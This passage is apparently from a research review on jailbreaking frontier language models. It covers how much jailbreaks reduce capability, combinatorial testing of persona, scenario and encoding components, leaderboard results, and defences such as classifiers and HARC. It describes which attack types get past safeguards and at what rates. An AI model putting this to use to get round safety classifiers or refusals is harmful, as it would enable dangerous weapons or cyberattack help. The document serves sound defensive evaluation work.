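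Many-shot demonstrations and fine-tuning reduce a model's capability very little. Adding a system instruction that told Llama-3.1-70B to answer also restored its answers without loss of capability. Breaking a refusal therefore doesn't have to make a model less capable, and the loss depends on how the attack breaks the refusal.

The low tax measured for demonstrations may be an underestimate. When a system prompt forbade the subject, the model answered the biosecurity questions less than 20% of the time with demonstrations. The original accuracy covers all the questions, so the comparison would be skewed if the model answered mainly easy ones.

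On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26% across attacks.

Souly and colleagues had earlier found that attacks that prevented more refusals tended to reduce answer quality more. They tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training and on ordinary knowledge questions. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship across their eight attacks. The results may differ because Souly and colleagues measured refusal by searching for refusal phrases, so an attack that produced gibberish would have counted as good at preventing refusals and bad for quality.

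### Losses on stronger models

In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported much smaller losses for Anthropic's strongest models at the time. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five test sets covering difficult science, biosecurity knowledge, virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Some jailbreaks used one technique, while others combined several, such as an encoding with a persona.

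For each jailbreak, the researchers also tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the most accurate, as a determined attacker might. The table averages the results over the five test sets.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
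| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking came from the cloning questions, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets, it lost an average of 3.5%. Even with a jailbreak, it was more accurate on every set than Sonnet 4.5 without one. Someone seeking dangerous help may therefore get more useful answers from a jailbroken strong model than from a weaker model that hasn't been jailbroken.

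### Complexity and model strength

The loss of accuracy depends on both the attack and the model. Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more tokens to the prompt generally reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This held both among attacks with encodings and among those without. How unusual the added text was didn't predict the loss.

Prompt length is only a rough measure of complexity, since a heavy encoding makes a prompt both longer and harder to read. In some replies that were checked, accuracy closely followed whether the model had decoded the question, and Opus 4.5 could decode several attacks that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Attacks without encodings reduced accuracy much more for Haiku 4.5 than for the more capable models, which generally lost less than 10%.

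A sophisticated attack can also be easy for the model to process. One automatically optimised attack got past Anthropic's safety classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, and it reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking on the harmless questions by only 2%.

These results don't show whether stacking techniques in itself lowers accuracy, because the researchers didn't compare each combination with its parts. The median jailbreak added about 4,700 tokens, probably far more than a persona, a scenario and a few instructions would add. A direct test would put questions with known answers inside every combination of components.

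Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger models as in smaller ones, which seems to contradict the 2026 results. The choice of attacks may partly explain the difference. The 2026 jailbreaks used fixed templates and encodings that preserve the question, so a stronger model can recover it, but no model can recover a necessary detail that a rewriting attack has removed. In some of their rewriting attacks, Nikolić and colleagues told the attacking model to leave the question unchanged, but it may not always have done so.

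The three Llama models also differed less in ability than their sizes suggest. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions scored 93.9% and 95.1% on school mathematics, and 79.2% and 82.8% on biosecurity. So comparing them is a weak test of whether greater ability reduces the loss.

It is less clear whether the loss is larger on harder tasks. The 2026 study found an average loss of 21.8% on the science questions, where reasoning helped most, and 12.0% on biosecurity knowledge, where it helped least. With only five test sets, other differences between them could explain this gap. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss did not increase steadily as mathematics problems became harder.

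Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, using tools and delegating work. Nine jailbreaks reduced the average score by 40%, with losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers had adapted these jailbreaks from ones written for single questions, and the agents only partly followed instructions to keep working in code. Jailbreaks designed for agents might reduce scores less.

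### What a higher success rate means for risk

The chance of a correct answer on one attempt is the chance that the model answers multiplied by the accuracy of its answers. Suppose a new component raises the share of requests answered from 40% to 60% but lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%. Attack success would rise by half, but correct answers would fall from 32% to 30% of attempts. If accuracy instead fell by 7.7%, from 80% to about 74%, correct answers would rise to about 44%.

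A higher success rate shows that the model's refusals have become less reliable, but it doesn't by itself show that an attacker gets more useful help. The 2026 results suggest that when strong models answer single questions, most of the additional answers would be correct. That inference is based on one family of models and on harmless questions, and the company's current classifiers stop most of the 28 jailbreaks.

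Attackers can also try several jailbreaks on the same request. Most of the jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested had low average scores, but choosing the best one for each request gave averages between 0.95 and 0.99 on three models. They used an automatic scorer to choose. An attacker who lacks the expertise to recognise a correct answer would find it harder to pick the best one.

Accuracy also matters more for some requests than others. A hateful message can do harm without being correct, while one wrong step can ruin a technical procedure. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so a high score on them doesn't show that the model gave an attacker anything new.

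*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* advises developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making it much less capable. Developers who want to claim such a reduction need to measure it for the particular model, attack and task.

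## How can developers test and defend against combinations?

A model that refuses plain requests can still be easy to jailbreak. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues gave four leading models 360 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They made each request ten times with no jailbreak, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with only one request. The researchers then put requests from the same set inside 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques. Of these combinations, 249 worked reliably on Gemini in at least one subject area, while none did on GPT-5.6 Sol.

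Testing components one at a time isn't enough. In the role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, harmful compliance never exceeded 26.4% with a single component but reached 80.2% with all three.

### Counting the combinations

If each of *k* components can be present or absent, a prompt can take 2<sup>*k*</sup> forms, counting the plain request. NIST (2019), the US standards agency, teaches software testers about the same problem with an example of ten components, which give 1,024 forms. The number grows further if order matters. *k* components make *k* × (*k* − 1) ordered pairs, so the 12 techniques in the study by Bugnot and colleagues made 132 pairs.

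Software testers often use a covering array, a small set of tests that covers every pair of settings. For jailbreak components, each pair has to appear in four states: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. For three components A, B and C, four prompts are enough: the plain request, AB, AC and BC.

*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives the exact minimum number of prompts needed to cover every pair of components. *N* prompts can cover every pair among up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) components, where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*, and ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. Six prompts can cover every pair among C(5, 3) = 10 components. The last column of the table ignores order.

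| Components | All combinations | Ordered pairs | Fewest prompts that cover every pair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 90 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 132 | 7 |
| 67 | about 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4,422 | 10 |

These designs require far fewer tests, but they suit software better than jailbreaks. In the role-play experiment, the four-prompt design would have included each pair of components but not the full combination, so the highest measured attack success rate would have been 65.8% instead of 80.2%.

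A covering array also can't measure interactions. In those four prompts, the scenario and the instructions each appear without the other only when the persona is present. Putting the prompts' success rates into the interaction formula gives 65.8 − 50.5 − 50.9 + 13.9, or −21.7 points, but the real interaction without a persona was +34.0. *TestifAI* (2026) makes the same general point about deep learning, where covering arrays have helped researchers produce varied tests but not predict how combined changes affect a model.

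Larger arrays put many components in each prompt. For ten components, the six prompts are the plain request and five others with six components each. For 67 components, each prompt would contain about 37. If two components in a prompt reinforce each other but another triggers a refusal, the prompt fails and the tester misses a dangerous pair.

Real components also have restrictions on how they can be combined. The leaderboard allows only one core strategy (the part that carries the request) and at most one transformation, such as an encoding. With 23 core strategies and 18 choices of transformation, including none, testing every strategy with every choice takes at least 23 × 18, or 414, prompts. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) notes that forbidden pairs make the smallest set of tests hard to compute, and that testers often adapt a design made for the unrestricted case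 instead.

NIST reports that most software failures come from one factor or a combination of two, and that none it has seen involved more than six. Nobody has shown that jailbreaks follow the same pattern. A software fault usually appears every time the same factors are combined, but a jailbreak succeeds on only some requests, so developers have to test each combination on many requests. A sensible compromise is to test a broad sample of combinations to find suspicious pairs, then run a full factorial experiment on those few components.

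Developers who already have a large collection of jailbreak prompts can check which pairs of components it contains. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues describe this approach in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* for cases where a covering array is impractical. *RACC* (2026) instead measures coverage by the safety-related concepts that prompts activate inside the model. That could help when two combinations look different but affect the model in the same way.

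### How the leaderboard tests combinations

Timm and colleagues call a single technique a primitive and a combination of two or more a composite. Each of their composites has one core strategy and can also include one transformation, a follow-up message and augmentations such as a persona. These rules allow more than 100 million variants. They tested 1,000 drawn at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

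To save money, the researchers tested in three stages, separately for each model and subject area. A variant first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area. They call a variant that passes all three stages a universal jailbreak. The table counts variants that passed in at least one area. The costs are estimates for an attacker who has the researchers' tools and searches at random. The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

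| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok, 6.3% of the random variants and 77% of the expert variants were universal jailbreaks. For Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Most random combinations fail, as they did for Bugnot and colleagues, so a developer who tests only random ones will underestimate a skilled attacker. Random testing was still a good guide to where these two models were weak. Across the ten pairings of model and subject area, the average success rates of random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93.

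The leaderboard also estimates what each technique contributes by comparing random variants that include it with those that don't. Every technique the expert favoured raised success on average, while many of those the expert left out had no effect or lowered it. These averages can't show which techniques reinforce each other, but the same data might. If each technique appeared in about half of the random variants, any pair would have roughly 250 variants in each of the four groups needed to calculate an interaction: both techniques, only the first, only the second, and neither.

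### How far to trust the counts

Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the leaderboard's automatic evaluator missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. If these error rates were the same for every variant, a variant would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

In biology, the evaluator missed a third of successes. If it missed a third for every variant, even one that always worked would score about 67% and wouldn't qualify. The misses must have been uneven across variants, because ten expert variants did qualify on the older Grok 4.3. But they still weaken the evidence of improvement on Grok 4.5, where none qualified.

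The zero success rates for Claude and GPT are more convincing, because people who checked 200 random replies from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks. Still, even if none of 1,000 random variants work, the true share that work could be as high as about 0.3%, or hundreds of thousands of variants in a pool of more than 100 million.

Timm and colleagues use the same techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with these weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily found example of the listed jailbreaks. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the researchers don't treat passing it as proof of security. They also didn't test harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. Developers therefore need to measure false refusals too.

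### Training on varied combinations

If safety training covers individual components but not their combinations, developers can train models on combinations. The WildTeaming project did this in 2024 with its WildJailbreak dataset, which combines tactics from real conversations with chatbots. The dataset also includes harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, so that a model doesn't learn to refuse every unusual prompt.

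A fair test of this kind of training would hold back some combinations, because a model may only learn to recognise the ones it was trained on. Training against many-shot attacks, for instance, only forced attackers to use longer prompts. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each new jailbreak into a reusable template and adding it to later tests.

Ordinary refusal training already carries over to some jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with harmless conversations. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 15.7%, but false refusals on two sets of harmless requests rose from about 9% to 26%. The success rate of an attack that disguises the request as computer code also rose, from 35.0% to 45.5%.

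A safety prompt takes fewer resources than more training, but its effect depends on what else the prompt contains. Adding demonstrations weakened one of the two safety prompts that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A separate classifier that reads the prompt and reply together can block an exchange even after the model has complied, so a combination has to get past two systems. If a combination got past the model 80% of the time and the classifier 5% of the time, and the two failed independently, it would succeed 4% of the time. In practice the two may fail on the same prompts, which would make the success rate higher.

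In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic's classifier blocked most of the jailbreaks almost every time, but it rarely blocked the automatically optimised one. Another jailbreak got past it on 84% of prompts for two of the three protected models. Some complex encodings got past it on 52% to 92% of prompts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

With only 25 prompts, each one counts for four percentage points. A jailbreak that the classifier blocked all 25 times could still get past it more than 10% of the time. An unblocked exchange also isn't necessarily harmful, since the model may have refused. Because all the prompts were harmful, the results don't show how often the classifier blocks legitimate questions.

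The leaderboard offers some indirect evidence that separate filters help. When Timm and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, Gemini's service blocked 97% to 100% of those about biology before the model began to answer, but at most 3% of those in any other area. Random testing found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in every area except biology. Grok 4.5 showed the same pattern, and its service blocked 81% to 83% of biology requests but at most 39% in any other area. The filters may be the reason, but stronger refusal training in biology or the evaluator's high miss rate there could also explain the pattern.

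Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in all five areas. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked less than 3% of the chemistry requests, yet testers found no universal jailbreak for chemistry, so blocking requests before the model answers isn't the only effective approach.

### Checks on the reply

Harmful instructions contain much the same information whatever persona or scenario produced them. A check of the reply alone can therefore detect them without analyzing the framing that misled the model. It can still miss an encoded reply, or a harmful task that the user has split into innocent-looking pieces.

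Timm and colleagues recommend checking the model's reasoning and internal states as well as its final text. Developers have to train a model to follow users' instructions about how to write its answers, but not its hidden reasoning, so an attacker may have less control over the reasoning. Checking internal states also fits the finding in *HARC* that signals of harm and refusal became strong again during replies to two of the three types of attack.

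The leaderboard's evaluator gives a rough idea of how hard it is to check replies. It missed almost a quarter of successful attacks, even though it judged each reply against the attacker's actual goal, which a deployed filter would have to infer. A lower threshold could help a filter catch more, but it would also block more harmless replies. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block 1,000 of every million harmless replies.

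### Tying recognition of harm to refusal

Some jailbreaks work even though the model internally registers the request as harmful. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, which stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to make that recognition lead to refusal. During fine-tuning, they measure how closely the model's hidden states align with its harmfulness direction (*p*<sub>harm</sub>) and its refusal direction (*p*<sub>ref</sub>). For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

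max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)

where *m* is the level that both signals should reach. If *m* were 0.5 and the signals were 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty would be 0.4, all of it for weak refusal. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies when either signal rises above zero. The researchers apply the same method to the beginning of the reply, because some attacks hide the harm until the model starts writing.

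The researchers compared HARC with other defences on four jailbreaks: automatic rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and requests disguised as code. The false refusals in the table are averages over two sets of harmless requests.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.0% | 9% | 63.2% | 9% |
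| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7% | 26% | 25.7% | 37% |
| Training on preferred replies | 6.7% | 35% | 32.4% | 16% |
| Circuit Breakers (redirects harmful hidden states) | 12.0% | 8% | 50.9% | 7% |
| RepBend (bends hidden states towards safety) | 7.8% | 84% | 1.9% | 100% |
| CAST (adds a refusal signal during use) | 35.5% | 27% | 58.9% | 13% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 6% | 13.3% | 3% |
| HARC and preferred replies | 1.5% | 15% | 26.0% | 8% |

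Developers can't judge a defence by attack success alone. RepBend stopped nearly every attack on Qwen by making the model refuse everything. Some of the internal edits by Chowdhury and colleagues had a similar drawback.

HARC has the best overall balance, but its lead depends on the model. It was far better than Circuit Breakers on Qwen but only slightly better on Llama. Its low rate of false refusals may come partly from a term that keeps replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's, and not just from linking the two signals. Fine-tuning on refusals didn't include that term.

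HARC lowered the success rate of requests disguised as code only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. It strengthens an existing harm signal, and these requests produce very little of one. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate of code-disguised requests fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, while each of the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against attackers who know about it and design prompts to defeat it. They found that someone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples, so HARC offers little security for models with public weights. The four attacks also don't include the combinations of persona, scenario and instructions that Chowdhury and colleagues measured. Running all eight versions before and after HARC would show whether it weakens the interactions or only lowers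 every success rate.

### Independent tests of current models

Google and OpenAI have released newer models since the leaderboard appeared. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In a public red-teaming competition the same month, success rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

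A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success, although real attempts aren't independent.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office obtained a feasible attack plan from each of four services in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The leaderboard tests whether a single prompt works on most requests, but a person with one goal doesn't need such a prompt. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies measured safeguards by the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Every system eventually failed, but for some the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

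Some models with public weights are far less robust. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that this Chinese model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests but on up to 99.4% with one technique. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% in every area tested for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Success rates this close to 100% make these models poor subjects for measuring how prompt components interact.

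Published results are usually broken down by subject area or combined into one overall score. Gray Swan's headline figures cover areas such as chemical and biological misuse. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five tests into an index that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Because the index includes both kinds of request, a model can't score well by refusing everything, but the overall score doesn't show which prompt components weaken refusal.

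MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports the gap between a model's safety with and without a jailbreak. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found such a gap in ten older commercial models, where attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time with direct requests and 86.0% with a fictional scenario. This comparison measures the effect of the whole jailbreak but doesn't separate the effects of its parts.

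The type of test can also change which model looks safest. Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly evaluated defences on single prompts, so many published success rates may not apply to longer conversations.

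Developers also have to decide which weaknesses to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A combination can score differently from its parts on all three. For example, an extra component may make a jailbreak work on more requests but make the answers worse.
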